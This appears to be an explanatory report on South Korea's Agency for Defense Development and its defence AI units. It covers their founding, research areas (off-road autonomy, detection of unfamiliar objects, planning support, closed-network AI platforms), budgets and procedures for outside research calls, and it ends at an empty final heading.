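# AI research at South Korea's Agency for Defense Development and its Defense AI Center

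## How the agency set up its AI centre: the official record

The Agency for Defense Development (ADD; Korean: 국방과학연구소) is South Korea's state laboratory for weapons research, based in Daejeon. Since 1970 it has developed many of the country's home-grown weapons, including the Hyunmoo missiles and the K2 tank. On 1 April 2024 the Ministry of National Defense opened a Defense AI Center at the Daejeon site, with about 110 civilian and military staff. By July 2026 ADD also had a Defense AI Technology Research Institute (국방인공지능기술연구원). ADD is largely closed to outsiders and does not allow photographs of anything beyond its main gate. Most public information about its AI units therefore comes from ministry announcements, notices to researchers and the affiliations listed on its scientists' papers.

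### What ADD does and who controls it

President Park Chung Hee's government founded the Agency for Defense Development (ADD) on 6 August 1970, when the United States was withdrawing some 20,000 troops from South Korea and Seoul wanted to make its own weapons. In a brochure from about 2015, ADD said that the country could not build a single rifle when the agency started. It described its mission as researching, developing and testing weapon systems and their core technologies. *Agency for Defense Development*, a page from UST, a South Korean graduate university of science and technology, describes ADD as the only national agency for defence research and development.

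ADD usually leads the development of a weapon's key technologies, while private companies develop the remaining parts and manufacture the finished product. Some weapons reach the forces without ADD's involvement. According to the brochure, ADD had developed 157 of the 868 types of weapon in service at the end of 2011, or 18%. Companies and the military had developed another 27% between them, and most of the rest came from abroad. ADD's share by purchase cost was 29%, so its weapons were on average more expensive than the others.

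The Defense Acquisition Program Administration (DAPA) buys South Korea's weapons and funds ADD. When it manages a purchase, it works with the weapon's future user. In April 2021, for example, DAPA told the National Assembly that it would start test evaluations of the KF-21 fighter that May with the manufacturer, Korea Aerospace Industries, and with the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, as Yang reported in *ADD, Establishment of Missile Research Institute for Hyunmoo-4 Development*. The armed services have had a smaller part in research. The Ministry of National Defense's *「Defense Innovation 4.0」Fostering Robust Armed Forces of AI Science and Technology*, the public outline of a 2023 plan for a smaller force that relies more on AI and other new technology, still listed giving each service the ability to do its own research and development as a goal.

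Authority over ADD is split between the President, the Ministry of National Defense and DAPA. The President appoints ADD's director for three years on the defence minister's recommendation, according to Yang's *The Future of ADD, Appointed Director After 6 Months*. The ministry's *2018 Defense White Paper* lists ADD as one of two government-funded institutions over which it was tightening supervision to prevent corruption. ADD receives money and programme approval through DAPA, whose parent body is the same ministry, according to the defence publisher Janes. For example, the Agency for Defense Development's *‘25 Future Challenge Defense Technology Research and Development Project Demand Survey* (2024) records that DAPA gave notice on 5 March 2024 that it had approved that year's plan for the Future Challenge Defense Technology programme, a scheme for ambitious early-stage research. Three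 weeks later, ADD invited outside researchers to suggest topics for 2025.

### AI work before the centre

ADD worked on autonomous machines long before it had a centre for them. The brochure from about 2015 included a robot for reconnaissance, mine detection and carrying supplies, as well as research on combat robots and joint control of crewed and uncrewed aircraft. ADD listed the robots under ground weapons and the aircraft research under aviation, and none of the six technical chapters was about AI.

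Work on military information systems has a separate, older history. In 1999, ADD absorbed a defence institute for information systems and opened an information technology research building in Seoul. 박 (2007), then ADD's head of policy planning, wrote in *자주국방의 첨병 ADD* that the department for information and command and control was in Seoul, while the headquarters and four weapons divisions were in Daejeon.

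On 22 January 2014 ADD added an advanced technology institute (국방고등기술원), which it described as a Korean DARPA, after the Pentagon agency that funds high-risk research. The institute was to combine emerging technologies and develop new ones, but it was not an AI laboratory. ADD named high-energy lasers, high-power electromagnetic waves, nanodevices and quantum communication as examples of its work on new kinds of weapons and future technology.

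ADD's 2021 reorganisation gave AI a place in the organisation chart. The reform had stalled because the director's post was vacant for six months. According to Yang, a team of about ten people had drawn up plans, but nobody could approve them until the deputy director, Park Jong-seung, took over in April. On 28 April DAPA told the National Assembly's defence committee that ADD would concentrate on secret weapons and on technologies for the more distant future. The new structure would include a Missile Research Institute, an advanced science institute and "Technology Centers" for rapid research in selected fields, such as space and AI.

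Grevatt, in *Seoul restructures ADD to stimulate military-technology advances*, counted three new institutes, one each for missiles, advanced science and technology, and testing. Until then, ADD had generally organised its research by land, air and sea. The advanced science institute would include a space technology centre, and Grevatt expected other priority fields to get similar units. Grevatt linked the restructuring partly to a May 2021 agreement between Washington and Seoul to lift the range limit on South Korean ballistic missiles. However, DAPA had already presented the plan in April, so the agreement cannot have been its origin, though it may have added urgency.

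ADD already had a centre with AI in its name in 2023, the year before the ministers came to Daejeon to open one. *Learning Terrain-Aware Kinodynamic Model for Autonomous Off-Road Rally Driving* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2023), a paper on fast off-road driving submitted that April, lists the "AI Autonomy Technology Center, Agency for Defense Development" on its first page as the employer of three of its four authors. The centre's name fits the pattern of 2021, and it was probably one of the technology centres that DAPA had promised. It is unclear when the centre opened or whether its staff moved to the new one in 2024.

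The advanced science institute was still operating shortly before the centre was founded in 2024. Its director's office drew up the plan for the topic survey in March of that year, and the contact e-mail address on the notice began with "kdarpa". The address suggests that the institute had inherited the role of its 2014 predecessor, but this is weak evidence.

### The founding on 1 April 2024

The government planned the Defense AI Center as part of a larger programme, Defense Innovation 4.0, and published the programme's basic plan in March 2023. Task 15 in the plan's public outline is to build a "defense AI foundation". It includes a legal basis for military AI, high-performance computing infrastructure and the entry "Establish Defense AI Center (2024)". In *Analysis of the current status of development of core technologies*, Kim (2023), writing from a government institute for defence technology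 planning, described the centre as already in preparation in the summer of 2023. The ministry established it in 2024, as scheduled.

Part of the motive was demographic. South Korea relies on conscripts, and the Ministry of National Defense put the number of 20-year-old men at about 290,000 in 2021 and projected that it would fall to 230,000 in 2035 and 130,000 in 2040. The ministry turned to machines to do work for which the military would no longer have enough conscripts.

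Defence Minister Shin Won-sik and Science Minister Lee Jong-ho both attended the founding ceremony at ADD, according to The Korea Times' *Korea launches research center in defense artificial intelligence*, which carried the report of the Yonhap news agency. The ministry gave the centre some 110 civilian and military personnel and three tasks:

- manned-unmanned teaming, in which crewed and uncrewed vehicles or aircraft work together on one mission
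- battlefield situational awareness, meaning a current picture of where forces and threats are, built from sensor data and reports
- the application of civilian AI to military use

At least the first of these was already well under way at ADD before the centre took it on. Shin had visited ADD on 12 January, less than three months earlier, for a briefing on AI-based teaming systems.

The centre seems more likely to have been meant as a laboratory than as a coordinating office for the whole ministry, although the Korea Times report says it would oversee AI development in the defence sector. Two of its three tasks are ordinary laboratory work, and the third is bringing in technology from outside. Its staff of 110, in an agency that employed about 3,400 in 2023, also fits a laboratory better. Overseeing all military AI would require authority over the services' own projects, and the ministry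 announced no such power.

On the same day, the two ministers signed a memorandum of understanding on AI, semiconductors, space and cyberspace. The ministries agreed to promote research that brings the private sector and the military together, and to use civilian and military facilities to verify research by universities and state-run institutes. Access to military facilities matters because a university group can build a target-recognition model but has no firing range or military vehicles to test it on. The parties to the memorandum were the two ministries, and the report gives no sum of money or deadline.

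The announcement is about the best possible source for the centre's opening date, remit and intended size, because the ministry decided them. The headcount, however, is a round number from opening day that does not separate new recruits from existing researchers given a new affiliation or officers on loan. The announcement contains no results because the centre had not yet produced any on 1 April 2024.

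The amount of press coverage doesn't add much either. The OECD's *South Korea Launches Defense AI Center to Advance Military Technology* (2024), an entry in a database of AI incidents, lists seven articles about the launch, all dated the same day. At least two derive from Yonhap, and three come from cryptocurrency news sites. The database classes the launch as an AI "hazard" on the general ground that military AI could cause harm later, though nobody had reported any harm from the centre itself.

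### The centre and the institute

Two years later, in April 2026, the home page of the Agency for Defense Development (ADD) listed ten fields of work, from missiles to space, but no AI unit. The closest field was "future technology", which mentioned the technologies of the fourth industrial revolution. ADD's director by then was Lee Geon-wan, according to Jeonbuk National University's (2026) account of a cooperation agreement signed that month.

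The Defense AI Technology Research Institute appears three months later in the Korean newspaper Electronic Times. In *미래전 승패는 무기 아닌 데이터…국방 AX, 선택 아닌 생존의 문제*, 정 (2026) identified Kwak Ki-ho (곽기호) as the institute's head and reported on Kwak's breakfast talk to a forum of IT executives in Seoul on 21 July 2026. Kwak argued that the outcome of future wars will depend less on who has the better weapon than on how fast a force can connect its data, reach a judgement and operate scattered weapons as one. Kwak also said the shift to AI had become a question of survival for the military.

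It is unclear how this institute relates to the Defense AI Center. ADD may have renamed the centre, merged it into a larger body or set up the institute beside it, but no source establishes which, or when. The 2024 announcement did not name a head whose later job titles might show the connection.

The Korean names suggest that AI research may have risen in rank at ADD between April 2024 and July 2026. Kim called the centre 국방 AI 센터, using the English loanword for "centre". Kwak's unit is a 연구원, or institute, the same word used for the advanced science institute of 2021. In the structure that Grevatt described, an institute of that kind stood a level above the technology centres and could contain several of them. If ADD kept to this usage, AI research did move up a level, and the simplest explanation is that the new institute took in the AI staff already at Daejeon. This inference rests only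 on the names, and a dated organisation chart or a notice of Kwak's appointment would settle the matter. Without such a document, it is safer not to assume that the two names refer to the same body, or to apply figures for the centre, such as the 110 staff, to the institute.

### Other bodies with similar names

The defence ministry's own AI hubs are a second source of confusion. On 12 October 2026 the ministry opened a research site at Pangyo Techno Valley, a technology district south of Seoul. Jhoo (2026) covered the opening in *Korea unveils 1st defense AI center to power next-generation combat systems*. Read alone, that headline suggests that South Korea had no defence AI centre before the autumn of 2026, while the OECD's entry, which has a machine-written summary, suggests that the "first Defense AI Center" dates from April 2024.

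The word "first" means something different in each case. Pangyo is the first of five regional hubs, and the ministry runs it with Ajou University. Its staff will collect data from physical operations to train humanoid and multi-legged robots for mine clearance, bomb disposal and chemical reconnaissance. The photo caption in Jhoo's article uses a more exact term for the site, "defense AI transformation hub", and Anadolu Ajansı's *Güney Kore ordusu sahadaki operasyonel verimliliği artırmak için robotlardan yararlanacak*, a Turkish report based on Yonhap, uses "AI transformation base". Both terms distinguish the site from the centre at ADD.

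Four more hubs were still being planned in October 2026. One in Yongsan, in central Seoul, will use classified military data for command-and-control applications. The Busan hub will work on maritime logistics, and the one in Yangjae, in southern Seoul, will work on automated target recognition for the Air Force. The fifth hub is the easiest to mistake for ADD's centre because it will also be in Daejeon. It will work on agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, with support from the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology. Jhoo's article mentions no role for ADD in any of the hubs.

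## What the researchers work on: systems and papers

ADD's known AI work falls into four areas: autonomy, perception, decision support and data. ADD's own researchers did some of it, and ADD pays companies or universities to do the rest. The projects range from a driving controller that worked in simulation to a study for which ADD was still seeking a contractor in March 2026.

### Autonomy: driving on rough ground

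An off-road vehicle has to predict how it will move over ground it has not yet reached, because it can't rely on the flat surface and good grip that a paved road usually provides. At high speed, a bump may throw it sideways or into the air, and by the time its sensors register the jump, it is too late to brake.

The 2023 paper on off-road rally driving, three of whose four authors worked at ADD, addresses this problem. The team trained a neural network to predict a vehicle's movement in three dimensions, including roll and pitch, from its current motion and the shape of the terrain ahead. Before acting, the controller generates many slightly different sequences of steering and speed commands, uses the network to predict where each would take the vehicle, and gives each a penalty, S. The penalty rises if the vehicle would become unstable or hit the ground too hard. It also rises if the network's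 prediction is uncertain, which steers the vehicle away from ground unlike any in the network's training data.

The controller then averages the sequences, weighting each in proportion to exp(−S/λ). The constant λ sets how strongly the low-cost sequences dominate. The vehicle carries out the first command of the averaged sequence, and the controller repeats the calculation.

On a simulated off-road track, the vehicle drove fast without losing control and did better than with a baseline method. This is good evidence for the method but weaker evidence about a real vehicle, because a simulator computes the forces between wheel and ground from equations that may be wrong for mud or loose gravel.

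Simulation seems to have remained part of ADD's robot work. In *AI model rivalry expands into defense sector*, Lee (2026) reported in June that South Korean technology companies such as Naver Cloud and NC AI were moving into military AI. The article's keywords include an ADD project, a modular robotic system, a simulator and the "simulation-to-reality gap", the loss of performance when a system trained in simulation is used in the real world. The keywords alone do not establish that these belong to a single project.

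Manned-unmanned teaming makes the driving problem harder because one crew cannot steer several robots while driving its own vehicle. Each robot has to handle the terrain with only rare help from the crew. The Korea Times report on the defence minister's January 2024 briefing at ADD is evidence only that work on such systems existed.

### Perception: recognising unfamiliar objects

In one of its earlier perception projects, run in-house between 2017 and 2021, ADD developed a way to extract targets in three dimensions and match them in real time, according to Majumdar in *South Korea develops 3D technology for guided weapons*. ADD used commercial satellite and aerial images because it wanted target data for places its staff could not visit. A satellite image shows mostly the roof of a building, while a missile may approach from the side. With a 3D model, a computer can work out how the target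 should look from the missile's angle.

This approach suits a target that planners have already chosen, but a reconnaissance drone also has to detect objects that nobody specified in advance. On 12 March 2026 ADD invited proposals for a study of this problem, titled 데이터부족 환경에서의 개방형 객체 탐지인식 방안 연구 (roughly, "methods for open-ended object detection and recognition where data are scarce"). The study is commissioned research, which ADD pays an outside university, institute or company to carry out.

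To see why ADD would want such a study, consider how an ordinary detector works. It picks out regions of an image that may contain an object and scores each region against a fixed list of classes. Suppose that the list is "tank", "truck" and "background", and that the detector gives a rocket launcher, which it has never seen, scores of 2.0, 0.5 and 0.1. The usual last step, called softmax, turns the scores into probabilities. The probability of "tank" is

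e^2.0 / (e^2.0 + e^0.5 + e^0.1) ≈ 0.73.

The detector therefore reports a tank with 73% confidence. The three probabilities have to add up to one, so the detector cannot output "none of these". The probabilities also depend only on the differences between the scores. If all three scores were ten points lower, the detector would still report a tank with 73% confidence, even though nothing on its list was a good match.

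The opposite error is also possible. If a training image contains an unlabelled rocket launcher, the training process treats that region as background, and the detector learns to ignore rocket launchers.

A shortage of images makes the problem worse. If every picture of a tank comes from the same summer exercise, the detector may learn to recognise the dusty field as much as the tank, and miss the same tank in snow. The armed forces cannot easily collect more pictures. In *AI 윤리기준을 고려한 국방 AI 적용 가속화 방안 연구*, a master's thesis on obstacles to military AI, 이 (2025) described dedicated military training data as essential but hard to obtain. Images of an opponent's equipment are particularly hard to get, since nobody can photograph it at will from every angle and in every season.

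The Korean word for "open-ended" (개방형) could mean either of two designs. An open-set detector can label an object "unknown" if it resembles nothing in the training data. An open-vocabulary detector compares part of an image with a written description, such as "truck carrying rocket tubes", using a model trained on very many captioned pictures. This second design suits ADD's problem well because it needs few military photographs. However, most captioned pictures are ordinary colour photographs, while many military sensors record heat or radar echoes.

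Under either design, the two aims in the title conflict. When a detector has seen only a few tanks, a tank from an odd angle can look as unfamiliar as a new kind of vehicle. With a strict threshold, the detector will label both "unknown" and raise many false alarms, while with a loose one it will label both "tank". A useful study would have to measure both how often the detector misses new objects and how often it rejects familiar ones.

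### Decision support: planning an operation

A military staff has to turn an order into a plan while reports about the enemy are still arriving. Decision-support software is meant to speed this up. In November 2022 Hanwha Systems, a defence electronics company, announced that a support centre affiliated with ADD had chosen it as preferred bidder to develop an AI service for recognising what is happening on the battlefield. The project had a budget of 15 billion won over four years, according to Yang, in *Hanwha Systems Develops Korea's First Defense AI Advisor*.

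ADD staff took part in a more recent design. In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, Park, Shim and Kim (2026) proposed software to draw up and compare "courses of action", the alternative plans a commander chooses from. Chong Hui Kim heads a division of ADD's "Defense AI R&D Institute", which is almost certainly another English name for the Defense AI Technology Research Institute. If so, the institute existed by April 2026, when the paper came out. Inwook Shim, now at Inha University, worked at ADD until 2022.

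Ji-il Park, a lieutenant colonel at the defence ministry, served at the Defense AI Center from 2024 to 2025. Park worked on AI policy there and planned which AI weapons the ground forces would need. The centre therefore did some work for the wider military as well as laboratory research.

The proposed system follows the steps that a human staff would take:

1. A language model reads the written order and extracts the unit's tasks and the commander's intent.
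2. Other models analyse the terrain, weather and enemy, and produce a map of enemy positions.
3. The system generates several plans that fit the task, the terrain and the available forces.
4. A simulated battle pits each plan against the enemy's most likely plan. The system compares the results by chance of success, expected losses and reliability, and recommends one.

Park and colleagues illustrate the third step with a battalion that must take a hill and a road. The enemy has two companies and a platoon in front and an understrength company behind them. Ridges across the battalion's path favour the defenders, while the road runs in the direction of the attack and helps the battalion move. The authors write that current AI can generate all the possible plans in such a case if it has good data on routes and forces. They report no experiment to support this and acknowledge that a real operation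 is much more complicated.

The design includes a map of enemy positions. Scouts and sensors will find only some of the enemy's units, so a generative model estimates where the others are. It learns typical positions from enemy doctrine, for example that command posts usually stand on high ground and artillery sits behind hills. It then adjusts these patterns to the actual terrain and the units already found. The map shows observed units in solid lines and estimated ones in dashed lines.

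This is also where the design seems most fragile. The completed map feeds the simulated battles, so a wrong guess about hidden artillery would distort the comparison between plans. The guesses will be worst when an enemy departs from its doctrine, which a clever enemy has good reason to do. Testing every plan against only the most likely enemy action is also risky, because the plan that does best may fail badly against a less likely but more dangerous one.

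Park and colleagues present an architecture but report no test results. They leave validation by simulation to future work and name data availability and robustness as open problems. A first experiment could withhold the positions of some units in a past exercise from the model and measure how far its estimates are from the real positions.

### Data: working on closed networks

Developers build AI software largely from free packages that other people write and update. On a closed network, which is cut off from the public internet to protect classified work, they cannot download the latest version directly, and they must make sure that outside packages contain no malicious code. 이 wrote that military security rules restrict the use of hardware and software and their movement in and out of military sites.

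ADD hired MakinaRocks, a South Korean AI company, to deal with this. In August 2025 the company announced a one-year contract worth 2 billion won for a platform in ADD's Defense Intelligence Data Center, according to AI Matters' *MakinaRocks Wins $1.45M Defense AI Platform Contract from South Korea’s ADD*. The platform is for "machine learning security operations", which means building security checks into the routine work of developing and running AI models. The main difficulty was letting developers use open-source software conveniently without weakening security, according to Venture Square's *MakinaRocks Wins Contract to Build MLSecOps Environment for Defense AI Weapon Systems*. The project's name links it to AI for weapons, so it would support the other three areas rather than office work.

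ADD has also reportedly built a generative AI service for its closed network, called Add+i, from open models in about three months. Open models suit such a network because ADD can run them on its own computers, whereas an ordinary commercial chatbot would send each question to an outside server. Three months is plausible for adapting an existing model, but far too short to suggest that ADD trained a large one from scratch. Such a service needs strict control over who can see which documents, and its logs need protection because researchers' questions could reveal what they are working on.

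The ministry's computing agency, 국방전산정보원, took a similar approach. It listed among its achievements for 2025 a chatbot for financial administration, built using a small open-source language model and the agency's own processors. The chatbot reached 90% accuracy in tests, and the agency was aiming for 95%. Such tools are probably being developed early because, as 이 pointed out, the military can obtain data for personnel and administrative systems more easily than for weapons.

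The ministry has since adopted the same approach on a larger scale. In July 2026 its head of AI planning, Jeon Jun-beom, described a plan to build a joint defence platform by adapting civilian language models and world models, which predict how an environment will change. The ministry considered adapting them more realistic than starting from nothing, given the time and money available, according to 남 (2026), in *국방부 "민간 모델로 한국형 통합 플랫폼 구축"…비용·데이터 장벽 극복*.

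### Does data matter more than weapons?

Kwak Ki-ho, the head of ADD's AI institute, argued in July 2026 that fast data connections will matter more than better weapons, referring to the recent war between the United States and Iran and to the war between Russia and Ukraine, 정 reported.

South Korea's own projects support one part of this argument, that its military data and computers are poorly connected. In July 2026 the ministry was still preparing to buy a platform that could train AI on classified data, a project expected to take about 15 months with a budget of about 21.4 billion won, according to 강 (2026) in *군사비밀 데이터도 AI 학습에 활용…국방 AI 플랫폼 고도화 착수*. AI computing was also scattered across the army, navy, air force and other defence bodies. The ministry had only begun to plan a joint data centre that October and expected to finish the plan in the second half of 2027, according to 강 (2026)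 in *육·해·공에 흩어진 GPU 통합…국방AI데이터센터 밑그림 착수*. Both are ministry projects, so ADD's institute depends partly on others for the connections that Kwak wants.

ADD's driving controller would improve a single vehicle, and its 3D matching would make a single missile more accurate, whether or not either shares data with anything else. Data therefore doesn't necessarily matter more than weapons. Fast connections can also spread mistakes. If a drone's detector misidentifies a rocket launcher as a tank, a good network will send that error to every unit within seconds.

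A proper test would run the same simulated battle twice, first with faster data sharing and the old weapons, then with better weapons and the old data sharing. Neither the driving paper nor the planning architecture includes this comparison. Kwak also leads a unit that would benefit if the military shifted money from weapons to data, which is another reason to want the comparison. There is much better support for the more modest claim that poor connections now limit what military AI can do in South Korea.

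### Rules on testing and human control

South Korea's general AI law, the AI Basic Act, has been in force since January 2026. Article 4 exempts AI that is developed and used only for defence or national security and that falls within categories set by presidential decree. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a civilian language model that the military has adapted, because the original developers did not build it only for defence.

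A separate law for military AI was still being planned in September 2026. The defence ministry presented it as part of a programme that also covers data, infrastructure and "sovereign AI", meaning AI that the country can build and control itself, according to *국방부, '소버린 AI'·국방AI법으로 신뢰 기반 구축 나선다* (오, 2026).

On 14 July 2025 the Defense Agency for Technology and Quality announced a working group on standards for AI weapons, with about 30 experts from the ministry, the armed services, ADD, companies and other bodies. The agency is part of DAPA, as MLex's *South Korea working on standards for AI-applied weapons development* (2025) reported. The group's first two standards were to cover data quality and model performance in detecting and tracking objects, according to Financial News' *'AI Standardization Working Group' Launched* (2025). Standards for decision support and autonomous systems were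 to follow.

Starting with object detection is sensible because it is easier to score than a battle plan. But if the test images contain only the classes on the detector's list, the performance standard will not cover the problem in ADD's March 2026 call. A detector could pass with a high score and still label every new type of vehicle a tank. The test set should therefore include objects the developers have never seen, chosen by someone else. This is more important because ADD belongs to the group and so helps write standards that its own systems may have to meet.

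The available statements on human control are recommendations. 이 named controllability as one of five ethical criteria for military AI, along with safety, transparency, robustness and accountability, and urged the military to establish such criteria. Park and colleagues write that the final decision must always rest with human commanders. They also want the software to explain its recommendations so that a commander can judge whether the recommended plan is the best one.

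An explanation would help only if the commander has time to use it. A commander with two minutes to choose between three machine-made plans has the final authority but can check very little. A binding rule would need to cover review time and access to the underlying reports, as well as who gives the order.

### Reading a secret laboratory's publications

ADD's publications are a better guide to its researchers' methods than to its weapons. Park and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy makes it hard to judge how advanced military planning systems are. They based their own account of military planning largely on public US Army manuals, one of them from 1994. A South Korean system in service would presumably follow the country's own doctrine and use classified data on North Korean forces, so it could differ greatly from the published design.

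The number of papers in each area is a poor measure of ADD's priorities. Researchers can publish a driving method tested in a simulator without revealing much, but the results of a missile's target-recognition trials would help an enemy. A field may have few papers because ADD neglects it or because ADD guards it most closely. Published results are more useful as evidence of the least that ADD can do. The driving paper shows that by 2023 ADD's researchers could build a controller that allowed for its own uncertainty, and they may have gone much further since.

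ADD's calls for outside research can reveal more about its weaknesses, because it has little reason to pay for a solution it already has. The March 2026 call is fairly good evidence that, two years after the Defense AI Center opened, ADD still lacked a satisfactory way to detect unfamiliar objects from few images.

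## Money, staff and partners: budgets, calls and outside analyses

South Korea's defence budget for 2026 is 65.9 trillion won, up 7.5% from 2025, according to the Ministry of National Defense's *Status of the defense budget over the last 5 years*. Choi (2026) reports in *South Korean Military-AI Integration* that the ministry and DAPA together have about 5.84 trillion won for research and development. This money is split among ADD, companies, universities and other institutes, and neither source gives ADD's share.

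### Four budgets

It is easy to mistake one of the following sums for another:

| Budget | Latest known figure |
|---|---|
| ADD as a whole | No separate figure in the totals above |
| ADD's AI unit | No public figure known |
| DAPA's AI-related core technology projects | About 2.08 trillion won, planned over many years (Kim's 2023 count) |
| AI spending by the ministry and DAPA together | 142.7 billion won in 2026 (Choi) |

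The 142.7 billion won, about 2.4% of the research budget, is for work such as command and control, intelligence analysis, target identification and autonomous driving. Choi describes it as four times the 2025 amount, but MLex's *South Korea eyes sharp rise in funding for AI projects in defense* (2025) put the planned rise for projects explicitly labelled as AI at just over 20%. Both can be right if they count different projects. A fourfold rise implies a 2025 budget of only about 36 billion won, which seems low for a military with nearly 200 AI-related projects in its plans, so Choi's figure probably covers a narrow group of priority projects. The ministry did not publish a full breakdown that would confirm this.

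Choi also lists 349.5 billion won for a "Future Defense Technology Project", about 40% more than in 2025. This may be the Future Challenge programme under another English name, though Choi does not connect the two. Either way, the budget covers more than AI.

Single contracts give a better idea of scale: 2 billion won for the MakinaRocks platform and 15 billion won for Hanwha Systems' battlefield service.

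### Staff, pay and leadership

ADD had about 3,400 staff in 2023, the latest year for which a headcount is known. Its AI unit opened with about 110 people, and no later figure is known.

The institute for rapid weapons acquisition (국방신속획득기술연구원), which is attached to ADD, advertised two permanent and ten fixed-term posts in its *2026년도 1차 공개채용 공고* (2026). For the permanent posts, it counts military service, the required degree and certificates towards starting pay, but no other work experience. An engineer with ten years at a software company would start on the same pay step as a new graduate. If the AI unit applies the same rule, it will struggle to hire experienced people from industry.

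There are figures on departures from 23 civilian state institutes, but no comparable ones for ADD. *30~40대 출연연 종사자 "퇴직합니다"* (정종오, 2026) reported data obtained by a member of the National Assembly. In 2025, new researchers with a doctorate earned 54.5 million won on average, only 5.7% more than four years earlier, and 155 researchers resigned, 88% of them in their thirties or forties.

The lawmaker, Kim Nam-guk, took this as a sign that the institutes have trouble keeping their core staff. But 155 people is only about 1.6% of the 9,524 research posts. The figures are better evidence of slow pay growth than of many researchers leaving, and they do not show AI specialists separately, whom companies may be more eager to hire.

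ADD also lost its director, Lee Geon-wan, whom the government dismissed on 28 August 2026, about eight months before the end of a three-year term, according to NewsTomato's *국방부, 윤석열정부 임명 국방과학연구소장 해임* (2026). The ministry said a DAPA inspection had found breaches of the law on public institutions and other rules, but the article does not specify the breaches. A long vacancy could slow ADD down, as one did before the 2021 reorganisation.

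### How outside researchers join

The Future Challenge programme pays for technology that might go into weapons the military has not yet formally requested. Universities, institutes and companies can bid for parts of a project that the Agency for Defense Development (ADD) leads, or they can lead a project themselves. ADD had calls of both kinds on its home page in spring 2026.

ADD set out the procedure for an outside-led project in *미래도전국방기술 연구개발사업 '26년 산학연 주관 개별과제 제안서 공모* (2026). The project was about mirrors and windows for megawatt lasers, but most of the conditions come from general rules, so an AI project would probably face the same ones. The planned steps were:

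1. ADD published the call on 19 February 2026, and applicants had until 23 March to send in a proposal.
2. In April, each applicant would present the proposal for 25 minutes to at least seven assessors and answer questions for another 25. Innovation and ambition count for 50 of the 100 points, and the budget for only 3. For each criterion, ADD drops the highest and lowest scores and averages the rest.
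3. A proposal with at least 80 points goes to ADD's programme committee for the final choice. If most assessors think it duplicates existing work, it fails whatever its score.
4. ADD would inform the winner in May. The winner would then write a detailed research plan, which ADD would approve by July, and the two sides would sign an agreement by August.

The laser project has a limit of 36 months and 4.8 billion won. If the parties signed on schedule, it could run until the summer of 2029.

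DAPA pays the full cost, and in principle the state owns the results. Researchers undergo government background checks and need the ADD director's approval before they publish, exhibit or patent anything. The laser team must still produce at least five journal papers, five patents and five conference talks.

These terms could put off good AI researchers. University groups depend on publishing quickly, and companies may not want to give up ownership of their software. ADD posted three repeat calls for Future Challenge projects between 23 March and 10 April 2026, which suggests that competition is thin. Under the rules for the laser project, ADD repeats a call if it receives fewer than two proposals. If the same rule applied to the other calls, at least some of the projects had attracted few proposals.

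Commissioned research follows a simpler process, in which ADD defines a study, invites proposals and announces the contractor it has chosen. On 30 March 2026, for example, it announced the contractor for a study of aluminium alloys. The March call on detecting unfamiliar objects is also for commissioned research, but ADD's home page did not yet list a contractor in April.

The MakinaRocks contract is the easiest of the AI partnerships to follow. It began in August 2025 and was due to end about a year later. The press reports date from the award, so they describe the planned platform but do not show whether ADD's developers now use it. Cooperation agreements, such as the one ADD signed with Jeonbuk National University in April 2026, are weaker evidence of joint research because institutions can sign them without funding a project or opening a joint laboratory.

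### Core technology: a separate programme

DAPA runs another set of calls with the Korea Research Institute for defense Technology planning and advancement (KRIT). This programme develops "core technology" for future weapons, timed to be ready when the military needs it. KRIT manages the outside projects on DAPA's behalf, and ADD is one of several bodies that carry out the research.

ADD's and KRIT's programmes are easy to confuse. A university's English translation of KRIT's *2025년 국방핵심기술 과제공모 안내* (2025) lists ADD as a joint organiser, while the Korean original lists KRIT. That call ran from 1 May to 30 June 2025 and covered only basic research and international projects. Basic research includes specialised laboratories and centres, mostly for universities and state institutes. These long-term military research groups are outside ADD and belong to KRIT's programme.

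In 2023, before the Defense AI Center opened, Kim, a researcher at KRIT, counted the AI projects in this programme. Kim went through the government's technology plan for 2022 to 2036 and sorted the projects that were under way or due to start into ten fields. Of 837 projects, 192 were related to AI, with a combined cost of about 2.08 trillion won, or 22% of the total:

| Area | Projects | Cost (billion won) |
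|---|---|---|
| AI platforms, including data, computing and networks | 46 | 514 |
| Battlefield recognition and judgement | 39 | 370 |
| Command decisions | 17 | 161 |
| Support and logistics | 6 | 50 |
| Autonomous missions | 42 | 466 |
| Manned-unmanned teaming | 16 | 355 |
| Equipment for future soldiers | 26 | 161 |

Kim found that very little of the platform work dealt with network security and argued that security needed more money. The count is useful history, but it measures plans rather than spending. Kim also counts every project on teaming, autonomy and soldiers' equipment as AI-related, although some of their funding will presumably go on hardware. The count does not separate ADD's projects from those of companies and universities.

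More recent figures cover actual spending, though not for AI alone. Kim, Park and Jang (2025), in *국방 R&D 예산 집행 실태와 유형별 특성 분석*, examined 224 projects that KRIT managed between December 2021 and April 2025. The projects had spent 325 billion won of their 590 billion won budget, or 55%. Some of the unspent money probably belonged to projects that were still running.

In applied projects, the median share of the budget spent rose from 17% in the first year to 78% in the second. This fits the complaint that defence projects start slowly, though Kim and colleagues did not test what caused the pattern. Their data exclude established defence contractors and ADD's own projects.

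### Slow budgets and requirements

At a seminar in Seoul on 12 August 2026, Choi Byung-wook (최병욱) of the telecommunications company SK Telecom described a mismatch between what military AI projects cost and how much the military can request for them. A project might need at least 3 billion won for infrastructure alone, but the whole project had to be requested at under 1 billion (이나연, 2026, *국방 AI도 '풀스택'…"예산·소요제기 체계 바꿔야"*). The military would then have to leave something out or split one system into several requests, which makes the parts harder to connect later. The mismatch is real even though SK Telecom would gain from bigger AI budgets.

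The government has begun to speed up the earlier steps. The Ministry of National Defense said in a May 2026 notice that from 1 July it would combine three reviews previously done in sequence: requesting a weapon, studying how to obtain it and verifying the need. This should shorten the wait, but it does not raise the limit on the request form. Son Dae-gwon (손대권), a former head of the army's logistics command, told the seminar that a policy of more flexible budget limits was under review.

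Both problems come from the wider procurement system, since ADD does not set the rules for buying weapons. The Future Challenge programme avoids part of the delay because its projects do not need a formal request from the military.

ADD is slow to commission research. In March 2024, it asked researchers to suggest topics for 2025. If the later steps followed the 2026 timetable, the chosen team would have signed its contract in August 2025, about 17 months later. That delay may not matter for a laser mirror, but an AI proposal could by then rely on an outdated model.

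### Closed networks and civilian tools

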